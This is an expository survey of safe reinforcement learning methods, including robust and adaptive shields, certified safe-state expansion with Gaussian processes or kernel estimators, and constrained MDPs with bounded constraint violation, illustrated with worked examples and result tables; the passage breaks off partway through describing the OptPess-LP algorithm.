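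The soundness theorem states that every policy the shield accepts keeps the probability of a violation within the limit $p$ under every plausible model. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the policy is also safe in the real environment. In the experiments, this holds with 95 per cent confidence. That confidence applies to the samples used to build the model, which the designer collects once. If those samples are misleading, the probability of a violation may exceed $p$ in every later episode.

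Conversely, the optimality theorem guarantees that for every policy that is safe under all plausible models, the shield accepts one that earns as much reward, provided the designer has computed the worst-case risks exactly. If the risks are approximate, the accepted policy earns almost as much, as long as the safest policy's estimated worst-case risk is strictly below $p$. If the designer builds the shield on a simplified model that leaves out details irrelevant to safety, the theorem also requires each sequence of simplified states and actions to correspond to only one sequence in the full environment.

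A policy can be safe in reality without being safe under every plausible model, and the shield may exclude it. The paper therefore also bounds the loss compared with the true restricted optimum. If rewards lie between $-Z$ and $Z$ and the risks in the learned model are exact, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}\;\min_T\left[\gamma^T+\frac{T\eta_{\mathrm{TV}}+\Delta}{\kappa+T\eta_{\mathrm{TV}}+\Delta}\right].$$

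Here $\eta_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest error in the learned transition distributions, and $\Delta$ is the largest resulting error in the worst-case risk. The safety margin $\kappa$ is the gap between the limit and the worst-case risk of a safe policy. The proof constructs a policy that follows the best policy for $T$ steps and then switches to a safe one, with a small chance of using the safe policy from the start. A larger $T$ delays the switch but lets model errors accumulate for longer.

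The theorem mainly guarantees that the loss vanishes as the samples increase, because both errors approach zero and so does the bound. At realistic sample sizes the bound may be loose. For example, with $Z=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\kappa=0.05$, $\eta_{\mathrm{TV}}=0.001$ and $\Delta=0$, the bound is smallest at $T=23$, where it is still about 8, and the expected returns of any two policies can differ by at most 20.

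### Where the first samples come from

Before training starts, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator for every state–action pair, including the dangerous ones. Their media-streaming task has 1,040 states and two actions, so 20,000 samples per pair would total 41.6 million. The guarantee covers the agent's training, but someone must already have tried the dangerous actions, either in a simulator or in earlier operation.

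An accurate enough simulator would remove this difficulty, but the designer could also use it to estimate the probabilities as precisely as computing time allows. The robust shield is most useful when the simulator is slow, or when the data come from past operation and nobody can collect more.

The experiments compared four ways of obtaining the model: exact probabilities, point estimates treated as exact, intervals with known possible transitions, and intervals without that knowledge. For the last, the designer has to know a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for any transition that can occur. Once the lower bounds for the observed next states add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, so there can be no unobserved next state.

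| Task | Violation | Permitted probability | States in the safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Using the fast rate more than 50 times | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, second version | Danger level above 20 | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Bomb grid | Entering a bomb cell | 0.5 | 225 |
| Bomb grid with medics | Not getting timely help after a bomb | 0.01 | 4,950 |
| Pac-Man | Meeting the ghost | 0.05 | 4,624 |
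| Slippery Pac-Man | Meeting the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

Both robust shields met the limit on every task where they could be computed. The shield based on point estimates often earned more reward but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. As the number of samples increased, the robust shields' rewards approached those of the shield built from exact probabilities. On slippery Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no policy met the limit in the worst case, and no robust shield existed.

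These results support the theory, but they are a weak test of strict limits. Four of the six tasks allowed a violation in half the episodes, and each evaluation used only 15 episodes. An agent that broke the rule in 5 per cent of episodes would complete 15 without a violation almost half the time.

### Updating the shield while the agent learns

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use initial samples. The agent is told which transitions are possible and collects all its data during training, starting each episode from the same state. Every 1,000 episodes, a program re-estimates the model from all the transitions so far and computes a new shield, while Q-learning continues throughout.

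By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.95 in the worst plausible model. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows every action whose safety probability is within 0.01 of the best. This fallback matters most at the start, when there is no data and many actions look equally unsafe, so the shield allows all of them.

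The default intervals come from a method that Suilen and colleagues proposed in 2022. It starts with a wide interval and treats it as if it rested on a few earlier observations, between 5 and 10 in these experiments. As long as the data fit the interval, each bound moves according to

$$\text{new bound}=\frac{10\times\text{old bound}+k}{10+N}.$$

If the interval starts at roughly 0 to 1, the action with an estimated risk of 0.05 meets a limit of 0.1 after about 180 trials, compared with 738 under Hoeffding's formula. However, this interval lacks the statistical guarantee that Hoeffding's formula provides. After 10,000 trials and 500 violations, it runs from about 0.050 to 0.051, but an estimate from that many trials is typically off by about 0.002, so the interval will often miss the true risk. A shield that assumes the worst model in such an interval is therefore less cautious than it appears.

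### Why a blocked action stays blocked

A robust shield blocks an untried action that could lead to danger, because the interval for its transition probabilities is still almost as wide as possible. The agent gathers no data on a blocked action, so the interval never narrows and the action stays blocked. Data on other actions don't help, since each interval depends only on trials of its own state–action pair. As Brorholt and colleagues point out, the shield doesn't distinguish actions known to be dangerous from those that are merely unfamiliar.

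Waiting longer therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may settle on the first route that the shield allows and keep collecting data about it while the shield continues to block the rest of the environment. This can even make the agent less safe if a safer route exists that it has never tried.

An optimistic shield avoids the trap by allowing an action until the data show that it is dangerous, so the agent commits violations while collecting the data. Suppose an action causes a violation with probability 0.3 and the limit is 0.1. With Hoeffding's formula and $\delta=0.05$, the shield blocks the action only after 47 trials and about 14 violations.

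Brorholt and colleagues keep the robust shield but let exploration bypass it. At each step, with probability 0.05, the agent picks an action at random from all available actions, including blocked ones. The method therefore reduces violations during learning but does not rule them out, and they prove no limit on how many occur. To escape the trap without trying blocked actions, an agent would need evidence from elsewhere, such as measurements in neighbouring states.

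### How the adaptive shield performed

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five environments and repeated each run 100 times. They compared the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent that received penalties for violations, and with an "oracle" shield that used the true probabilities.

- In the aircraft environment, the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
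- In the antlion environment, an ant must get past a predator that it may slip towards.
- The sinkholes environment has several goals and several holes.
- In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows its choice for 100 steps.
- In the gravity environment, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well without being dragged in.

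In most of these environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle shield, but it could reduce reward far more. In the gravity environment, the final unshielded policy earned 30.35, with 99.2 per cent of episodes unsafe. With the oracle shield, 4.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe and the reward was 19.86. With the adaptive shield, 4 per cent were unsafe and the reward was only 8.27. Most of the difference in reward between the two shields probably comes from not knowing the transition probabilities.

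The number of steps the shield looks ahead had a large effect. The table shows the final policy's mean reward and its share of unsafe episodes.

| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57; 40.1% | 24.61; 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57; 40.1% | 22.16; 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57; 40.1% | 13.55; 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12; 0.0% | 8.27; 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12; 0.0% | 1.24; 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer gave the same result as no shield. The agent took the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes. The risk builds up along the road, but the agent can avoid it only at the start, so the shield has to look far enough ahead to detect the risk before the agent chooses a road. The change was gradual in the gravity environment, where each increase in lookahead improved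 safety but reduced reward.

When Brorholt and colleagues limited random exploration to the actions that the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in the antlion and gravity environments. In the aircraft environment, robust shields did not always produce safer policies than optimistic ones. The agent first found an imperfect route that looked safer than less familiar alternatives, so the robust shield kept the agent on it. With the default settings, the shield mostly used its fallback, and 8.3 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, against a target of at most 5 per cent.

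Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In the antlion environment, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5 to 9.7 per cent. The first update then uses a quarter as much data, so the shield may block useful routes too early. In the sinkholes environment, however, updating every 250 or 500 episodes earned more reward than updating every 1,000.

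### Knowing only the part that matters for safety

An earlier method, *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021), avoids the trap by assuming that the designer knows the risks but not the rest of the environment. The paper gives the example of a robot arm that may overheat. An engineer can describe how movement heats the motor without knowing where the arm will have to reach. The method limits the expected total cost of an episode and needs a small model of the features that affect this cost. The agent has to learn the rewards and all other transition probabilities.

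The small model may merge two states only if every action has the same cost in both and leads to the same distribution over merged states. A policy based only on the merged states then has the same expected cost in the small model as in the real environment. The agent can follow this "abstract" policy safely from the first episode, but it may get less reward than the best policy within the limits because it ignores features that affect only the reward.

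One of the test environments shows the difference. The first step leads to state X with probability 0.9 and to state Y with probability 0.1. One action always costs 1 and earns 1 point in X but nothing in Y. Another action is free and earns 1 point in Y but nothing in X. The limit on expected cost is 0.1. Cost depends only on the action, so the small model merges X and Y.

| Policy | Chance of the costly action in X | In Y | Expected cost | Expected reward |
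|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Restricted optimum | 0.111 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Full policy that assumes X has probability 0.8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 |
| Full policy with a tightened limit | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

A full policy, which distinguishes X from Y, can reach the optimum, but whether it stays within the limit depends on how often the agent lands in X, which the agent has to estimate. If its interval for that probability is 0.8 to 1, an optimistic agent assumes 0.8 and breaks the limit, as in the third row.

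AlwaysSafe computes the full policy's highest expected cost under any plausible model, and uses the policy only if this cost is within the limit. Otherwise it falls back on the abstract policy. This test alone can be too strict, because the best policy usually has an expected cost right at the limit, so even a little uncertainty makes it fail. A refined version therefore recomputes the full policy with a lower limit until it passes. In the example, lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.08 gives the policy in the last row, which is safe for any probability in the interval and already earns more than the abstract policy.

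Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode of learning. They tested it on three small tasks, with 100 runs each. On the two tasks where the small model left something out, the refined version reached the restricted optimum without exceeding the limit, but the basic test did not. On the third task, a walk beside a cliff, the purely optimistic algorithm OptCMDP exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes.

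AlwaysSafe can keep collecting data because it always has a safe policy to follow, and because a limit on expected cost lets the agent take a costly action occasionally. In the example, the abstract policy takes the costly action in one episode out of ten, and each of those episodes has a cost of 1, ten times the limit on expected cost.

The method is less useful when much of the environment affects safety. On the cliff task, safety depended on the agent's full position, so the designer had to supply every transition probability and the agent learned only the rewards. The safety guarantee also requires the small model to be exact, and Simão and colleagues left the effect of an approximate model to future work.

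## Expanding a set of states certified as safe

An agent can infer from measurements in neighbouring states that an untried action is safe, provided that safety changes gradually from one state to the next. A rover on gently sloping ground, for example, can infer that there is no cliff one metre ahead. Several algorithms use such inferences to enlarge a set of safe states step by step. They assume that the agent knows how it moves but not which states are dangerous.

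### Safety as the ability to return

An earlier approach defines safety by whether the agent can get home. Most exploration algorithms assume that an agent can eventually reach any state from any other, a property called ergodicity. A crashed helicopter violates this assumption, because it cannot take off again. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore require the agent to preserve its ability to return. Suppose an operator recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. An exploration policy is safe at level $p$ if some return policy $\pi_r$ satisfies

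$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent reaches home from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\big)\ge p.$$

The probability of returning covers both random outcomes and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. If the way home is either up or left and the agent doesn't know which, the agent is not safe, even though a way home certainly exists.

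Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof turns a logical formula into a maze. Each clause, such as "X or Y or not Z", becomes three passages, and a passage is open if its term is true. The agent does not know which variables are true. It has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula can be satisfied, because some choice of truth values then opens at least one passage for every clause.

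Their algorithm avoids this difficulty by imposing a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It plans with the average transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In one grid example, the agent has a 0.2 chance of being unable to return from a move, and the algorithm overestimates this risk by a factor of two, so it can reject policies that are safe enough.

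Despite this caution, the safe explorer learned more than an unrestricted one. In a simulation using a map of a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, the unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced the entropy of its terrain model, a measure of uncertainty, by 3,214. A rover with a safety level of 0.98 reduced it by 7,680, and one with a level of 0.7 by 35,975.

Moldovan and Abbeel also argue against defining safety by a list of safe states. In their counter-example, a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state but differ in how often the agent takes a risk there. The objection does not apply if moves are deterministic and each state's safety is fixed, because a state that is safe on one visit is then safe on every visit. The algorithms that follow make both assumptions.

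### Certifying a cell before entering it

SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, starts from a set of states that the designer knows to be safe, called the safe seed. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby states tend to have similar values, to the agent's noisy measurements of the safety value. For each state $s$, the model gives an interval for this value, from a lower bound $l_t(s)$ to an upper bound $u_t(s)$.

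The second ingredient is a smoothness constant $L$, also called a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the safety value can change per unit of distance. If $d(s,s')$ is the distance between two states, a certified state $s'$ shows that $s$ meets the safety threshold $h$ when

$$l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h.$$

In this example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a row of eight cells. The threshold is 0 and the smoothness constant is 1 per cell. After the agent measures a cell, the lower bound for that cell is 0.2 below the true value.

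| Cell | True safety value | Lower bound after measuring | Lowest possible value of the next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | – | – |
| 6 | −0.5 | – | – |
| 7 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 8 | 1.4 | – | – |

The agent certifies cells 2, 3 and 4 in turn but stops before cell 5, even though cell 5 is safe. If more measurements in cell 4 raise its lower bound to 1.0, the agent can certify cell 5 and enter it. It can go no further, because even a perfect measurement of 0.4 in cell 5 allows a value as low as −0.6 in cell 6.

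### Why a safe state also needs a way back

A certified state is useful only if the agent can reach it through other certified states. The agent must also be able to get back from it, a requirement called returnability. Suppose the step from cell 3 to cell 4 is a drop that the agent can't climb back up. Entering cell 4 breaks no rule, but the agent could then never return to cells 1 to 3. Even with further measurements, it could explore only cells 4 and 5.

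To check that the agent can return safely, SafeMDP starts with the previous certified set and adds every state that passes the smoothness test and has an action leading into the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. Any state left out has no safe return route, so the agent does not enter it.

The agent prioritises expanders, which are certified states where a favourable measurement could certify a new state. It takes the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval.

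Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies everything it can safely learn about, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the row of cells, the guarantee covers cells 1 to 4 when the tolerance is 0.2, while perfect knowledge would add cell 5. The bound on the number of measurements contains $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance raises the bound at least fourfold.

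The SafeMDP experiments used a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain, with a hill too steep for the rover to climb and a crater it could not get out of. Each strategy ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | No unsafe action; explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| SafeMDP without expanders | No unsafe action; explored only a small part |
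| No check for a way back | Soon got stuck |
| No safety threshold | Attempted an unsafe action at the crater's edge |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe action |

The comparison shows that the rover needed both the threshold and the way back. It does not test the theorem's guarantee, because the researchers used narrower intervals than the theorem requires, which were meant to provide safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. They also certified states directly from the Gaussian process and used the smoothness constant only to find expanders.

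### Adding reward

SafeMDP maps the safe region but does not optimise reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a second phase. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the certified set as SafeMDP does, then stops expanding and looks for the best policy inside the set, using a second Gaussian process to model the unknown rewards. It plans as if each state's reward were at the top of its confidence interval, so the agent visits states that might be valuable until it has measured their rewards well enough.

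Mapping the whole safe region can waste time if the best rewards are close to the start. SNO-MDP therefore has an early-stopping test, which uses an optimistic set of states that might turn out to be safe. The test assigns the highest plausible reward to uncertified states in this set and the lowest plausible reward to certified states. If the best plan under these rewards stays inside the certified set, further expansion cannot improve the policy, and the agent moves to the second phase. A more practical version of the test weights each uncertified state by its probability of being safe, but it lacks the guarantee of near-optimality.

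Wachi and Sui compared the variants on a 40×30 grid of Martian terrain. The table shows the reward collected over the episode as a share of what an agent with full knowledge would earn. No method took an unsafe action.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with guaranteed early stopping | 0.78 |
| Earlier method that pursues safety and reward together | 0.59 |
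| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

Without early stopping, SNO-MDP did worse than the earlier method, which has no guarantee of near-optimality. A theorem guarantees that SNO-MDP's policy is near-optimal except at a limited number of time steps, but these exceptions can take up much of an episode.

### A cheaper estimator

The main practical drawback of Gaussian processes is that the cost of an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the measurements makes an update about eight times as expensive. CoLSafe-MDP, the algorithm of Murali and colleagues, keeps the two phases of SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements:

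$$\hat m_t(s)=\frac{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}K_\lambda(s,s_\tau)\,\tilde m(s_\tau)}{\kappa_t(s)},\qquad \kappa_t(s)=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}K_\lambda(s,s_\tau).$$

Here $\tilde m(s_\tau)$ is the measurement at step $\tau$, and $K_\lambda$ is a weight that drops to zero beyond a distance $\lambda$, the bandwidth. The simplest choice gives every measurement within the bandwidth a weight of 1, which makes the estimate an ordinary average. The program stores a few running totals for each state. A new measurement changes only the totals of states within the bandwidth, so the time an update takes doesn't depend on the number of earlier measurements.

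The true value lies within $\beta_t(s)$ of the estimate, where

$$\beta_t(s)=L\lambda+\frac{\sigma}{\kappa_t(s)}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+\nu_t(s)}\Big)}\,\sqrt{1+\nu_t(s)}.$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ describes the size of the noise, $|S|$ is the number of states and $\nu_t(s)$ is the sum of the squared weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bounds on both reward and safety hold for all states and time steps at once. If a state has no measurement within the bandwidth, its bounds are infinitely wide.

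The first term, $L\lambda$, accounts for the bias from averaging measurements across neighbouring states, whose true values can differ by up to $L\lambda$. The second term accounts for noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The table applies the formula to the paper's 20×20 grid, where $L=0.08$, $\lambda=1$, $\sigma=0.04$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| Measurements within the bandwidth | Bias term | Noise term | Confidence width |
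|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.253 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.062 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.080 | 0.002 | 0.082 |

### The two phases and their guarantees

CoLSafe-MDP uses these intervals to maintain two sets. The pessimistic set contains the states that the agent can certify from lower bounds, reach and return from. The optimistic set passes the same tests with upper bounds, so it contains every state that might still prove safe. The agent moves only within the pessimistic set. In the first phase, it repeats these steps:

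1. Update both sets from the latest intervals.
2. Find the expanders, which here are the pessimistic states with an action that leads to a state only in the optimistic set.
3. Choose the expander with the widest interval, or the least certain pessimistic state if there are no expanders.
4. Go there by the shortest path within the pessimistic set and update the estimates.

The phase ends when no interval in the pessimistic set is wider than $2\bar\beta$, where $\bar\beta$ is a precision, greater than $L\lambda$, that the designer chooses. In the second phase, the agent plans with optimistic rewards inside the pessimistic set, and its reward measurements continue to improve the estimates.

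The proof that the agent never enters an unsafe state, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is by induction on the certified set. The safe seed contains only safe states. Suppose the current set does too, and the agent uses a state $s'$ in it to certify a new state $s$. If all the intervals are correct, and $g$ is the true safety value, then

$$g(s)\ge g(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h.$$

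The new state is therefore also safe. All the intervals are correct with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the safety guarantee holds throughout learning with at least the same probability.

The near-optimality theorem limits how much reward the final policy gives up. Its expected return falls short of the best policy within the safe space by at most

$$\frac{2\bar\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the settings above and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, $\bar\beta$ must exceed 0.08, so this bound is above 16. If the highest reward per step is 1, no policy can earn more than 100, and the theorem allows a loss of about a sixth of this maximum.

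The bound on learning time is also loose. Reaching a precision of 0.1 takes about 100 measurements per state. If the longest path within the certified set is 38 steps, the bound for the first phase is about 1.5 million steps. Murali and colleagues expect the phase to end sooner in practice, because each measurement also informs the estimates for neighbouring states.

Murali and colleagues also do not prove how far CoLSafe-MDP's certified set will extend, whereas Wachi and Sui prove that SNO-MDP eventually certifies every state that the agent can safely learn about to the chosen accuracy. CoLSafe-MDP's stopping rule checks only how precisely the agent has measured the states already certified. The agent could in principle stop just as new states were about to qualify, and the best policy might need them. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann,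 Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier algorithm for tuning robot controllers that avoids this problem by also requiring that the set has stopped growing. The same condition would be a natural addition to CoLSafe-MDP.

### Grid and Martian terrain experiments

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP against SNO-MDP with guaranteed early stopping. On a 20×20 grid with random rewards and safety values, the two reached similar rewards without a safety violation. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations but less computing time, and its running time stayed nearly constant as the number of iterations rose from 50 to 300.

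The second test used a 40×40 grid of Martian terrain. Slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe and made up one sixth of the grid.

| Measure | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| States certified as safe | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward in the second phase | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time, first phase | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, second phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

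CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many states as SNO-MDP, but the reported count does not fit a 40×40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells, about 1,330 of them safe. Either the count or the stated grid size is wrong, or the count measures something other than distinct cells. The comparison also favours CoLSafe-MDP, because SNO-MDP's early stopping is meant to leave states uncertified when they cannot improve the policy. The difference in reward is better evidence, since SNO-MDP apparently stopped before it had found the most valuable area. It is unclear how much of that difference is due to the estimator, because the result also depends on how the researchers tuned SNO-MDP. They report that they had to change its published settings to reproduce its earlier results.

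### A safe area behind one dangerous cell

All these optimality results are relative to the best policy within the safely reachable region, the states that the agent can certify step by step from its safe seed. In the row of eight cells, cells 7 and 8 are safe but lie behind cell 6, which is dangerous. If cell 8 contains a prize, the agent never collects it but still counts as near-optimal under these theorems.

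In this case, knowing the safety values would not help, because the agent can get past cell 6 only by entering it. If the agent could also jump two cells at a time, knowing the values would let it jump from cell 5 to cell 7 and collect the prize. The learner still couldn't make that jump, because a value of 0.4 in cell 5 means the value in cell 7 could be as low as −1.6.

More measurements do not solve this problem. If the nearest dangerous state is at distance $D$ from a given state, the given state's safety value must be less than $h+LD$, because the value can fall by at most $LD$ over that distance. From that state, the smoothness rule can therefore certify only states closer than $D$. States at distance $D$ or more can be certified only from other states.

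For the same reason, the agent cannot pass a dangerous cell along a corridor one cell wide. The upper row of the small grid, directly above the forbidden cell, is such a corridor. The agent cannot certify the upper cell of column 4 from measurements taken to the left of the forbidden cell or directly above it, whatever the safety values of the open cells. It needs a wider corridor, where it can take measurements further from the danger.

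### When the assumptions fail

The safety guarantee depends on the smoothness constant. Suppose the designer sets it to 0.5 instead of 1 in the row of cells. The measurement in cell 2 then wrongly certifies cell 6, four cells away, because $2.4-4\times0.5=0.4$. The agent later measures a much lower value in cell 5, but cell 6 stays certified because the algorithms never remove a state from the certified set. The agent may then enter cell 6, where the true value is −0.5. If the designer sets the constant to 2, the agent can't certify even cell 2 and never leaves its starting cell.

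Murali and colleagues suggest that designers can estimate the constant from data. But data from safe states may not show how fast safety changes elsewhere, and a sudden drop in safety breaks the assumption without warning.

The starting state must be safe by a wide enough margin to certify a neighbour. Cell 5 of the row is safe, but its lower bound is less than 1, so an agent that starts there can't certify either neighbour. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose initial controller barely moves it. That controller is useless for the task but good enough to start exploring. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies a similar idea to continuous environments, starting from policies trained offline or in simulation and gradually expanding a set of safe policies.

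The bias in CoLSafe-MDP is easier to deal with, because the designer chooses the bandwidth. In the row of cells, a bandwidth of 1 would give a bias term of 1, large enough to prevent most of the certifications in the table. A bandwidth of 0.05 would reduce it to 0.05, but each estimate would then use only measurements from its own cell, so the agent would have to spend longer measuring each cell. On a finite grid, the designer can therefore make the bias as small as necessary by reducing the bandwidth, although this slows exploration. Collecting more data at a fixed bandwidth would not reduce the bias.

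Deterministic movement is the assumption most likely to fail on a real robot. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) ran 80 trials on simulated grids where the robot moved in the intended direction with a probability of only 0.35 and otherwise slipped into one of the two adjacent diagonal cells. A method that ignored this randomness entered an unsafe state in 65 per cent of trials. Their own method had no violations and reached the goal every time.

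Shinde and colleagues achieve this by changing the test for whether the agent can return. Every possible outcome of an action must now lie in the safe set, and the agent must be able to keep trying until it returns, however often it slips. This resembles the winning region of a classical shield and has the same drawback, since even a tiny chance of slipping into an uncertified cell rules out an action. The designer must also know which slips are possible. If the agent has to learn them, it faces unknown transition probabilities as well as unknown hazards.

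## Keeping expected cost within a limit in every episode

To certify states as safe, an agent has to know how it moves and how quickly safety can change from one state to the next, but it can keep the expected total cost of an episode within a limit without knowing either. It can find out whether an unfamiliar action is costly by taking it only rarely, which adds little to the expected total. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of costs that suit such a limit: the average power that a wireless transmitter radiates, and how often an autonomous car brakes or accelerates.

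### A linear programme over visit frequencies

A constrained MDP (CMDP) states this problem formally. In the version used here, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. Let $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ be the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy $\pi$. With a cost limit of $\tau$, the restricted optimum solves

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le\tau.$$

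The equation for Q-values no longer identifies the best policy, because the cost an agent can accept in one state depends on how much it incurs in others. The best policy may also have to choose actions at random. As *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* explains, the standard solution is to optimise visit frequencies instead of a policy. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. Expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear programme:

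$$\begin{aligned}\max_{q\ge0}\ &\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le\tau,\\ &\sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for } h>1,\\ &\sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mu(s).\end{aligned}$$

The second line requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there from the previous step. In the third, $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. Once a solver finds the best frequencies, the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ with probability $q_h(s,a)/\sum_b q_h(s,b)$.

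The example used earlier for AlwaysSafe shows how this works. The agent lands in state X with probability 0.9 and in state Y with probability 0.1. The costly action costs 1 and earns 1 point in X, the free action earns 1 point in Y, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. The linear programme gives these frequencies:

| State | Costly action | Free action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
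| Y | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In X, the agent therefore takes the costly action with probability $0.1/0.9\approx0.111$. No deterministic policy does as well, because always taking that action in X would cost 0.9 and never taking it would leave the limit unused.

### Signed and strict violation

A learning agent cannot set up the correct linear programme because it does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* analyses several algorithms that estimate these quantities. The first, OptCMDP, uses the data to build confidence intervals before each episode. It then runs the policy that looks best under the most favourable values in those intervals, including the lowest plausible costs. The best policy within the limit therefore always remains a candidate, but policies that break the limit also remain candidates until there is enough data to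 exclude them.

The total violation over $K$ episodes is again either a signed sum or a strict one, which counts only the excesses:

$$\text{signed}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\big),\qquad \text{strict}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\,V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\big\}.$$

Many papers call the strict version "strong" violation. Regret also has two versions, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more reward than the restricted optimum and so have negative regret for that episode.

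Over $K$ episodes, OptCMDP has strict regret and strict violation of order $\tilde O(\sqrt K)$, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. A total of this order roughly doubles when the number of episodes quadruples, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero.

OptCMDP has to solve a linear programme with about $|S|^2|A|H$ unknowns before every episode. The Lagrangian method needs less computation. The agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, which is an ordinary MDP problem, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ after an episode that exceeds the cost limit and lowers it after one that stays below. For these algorithms the paper proves only signed bounds, in which episodes below the limit can offset violations in others.

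Suppose the limit is 10 and there are two policies. Policy A earns 20 at a cost of 15, and policy B earns 10 at a cost of 5. The restricted optimum chooses each with probability one half, so it earns 15 at an expected cost of 10. When the price is below 1, the agent prefers A, which breaks the limit and pushes the price up. When the price is above 1, it prefers B, which brings the price down again. If the agent ends up alternating between the two, each pair of episodes adds the following to the totals:

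| | Policy A | Policy B | Signed total | Strict total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost above the limit | 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reward below the restricted optimum | −5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

By the signed measure, this agent behaves perfectly. By the strict measure, it never improves.

### Zero violation with a known safe policy

An agent that starts with no information cannot be sure of meeting the limit even in its first episode. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, therefore assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy $\pi^0$ whose expected cost $c^0$ is below the limit. It may be a poor policy in other respects. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, repeats these steps in every episode:

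1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
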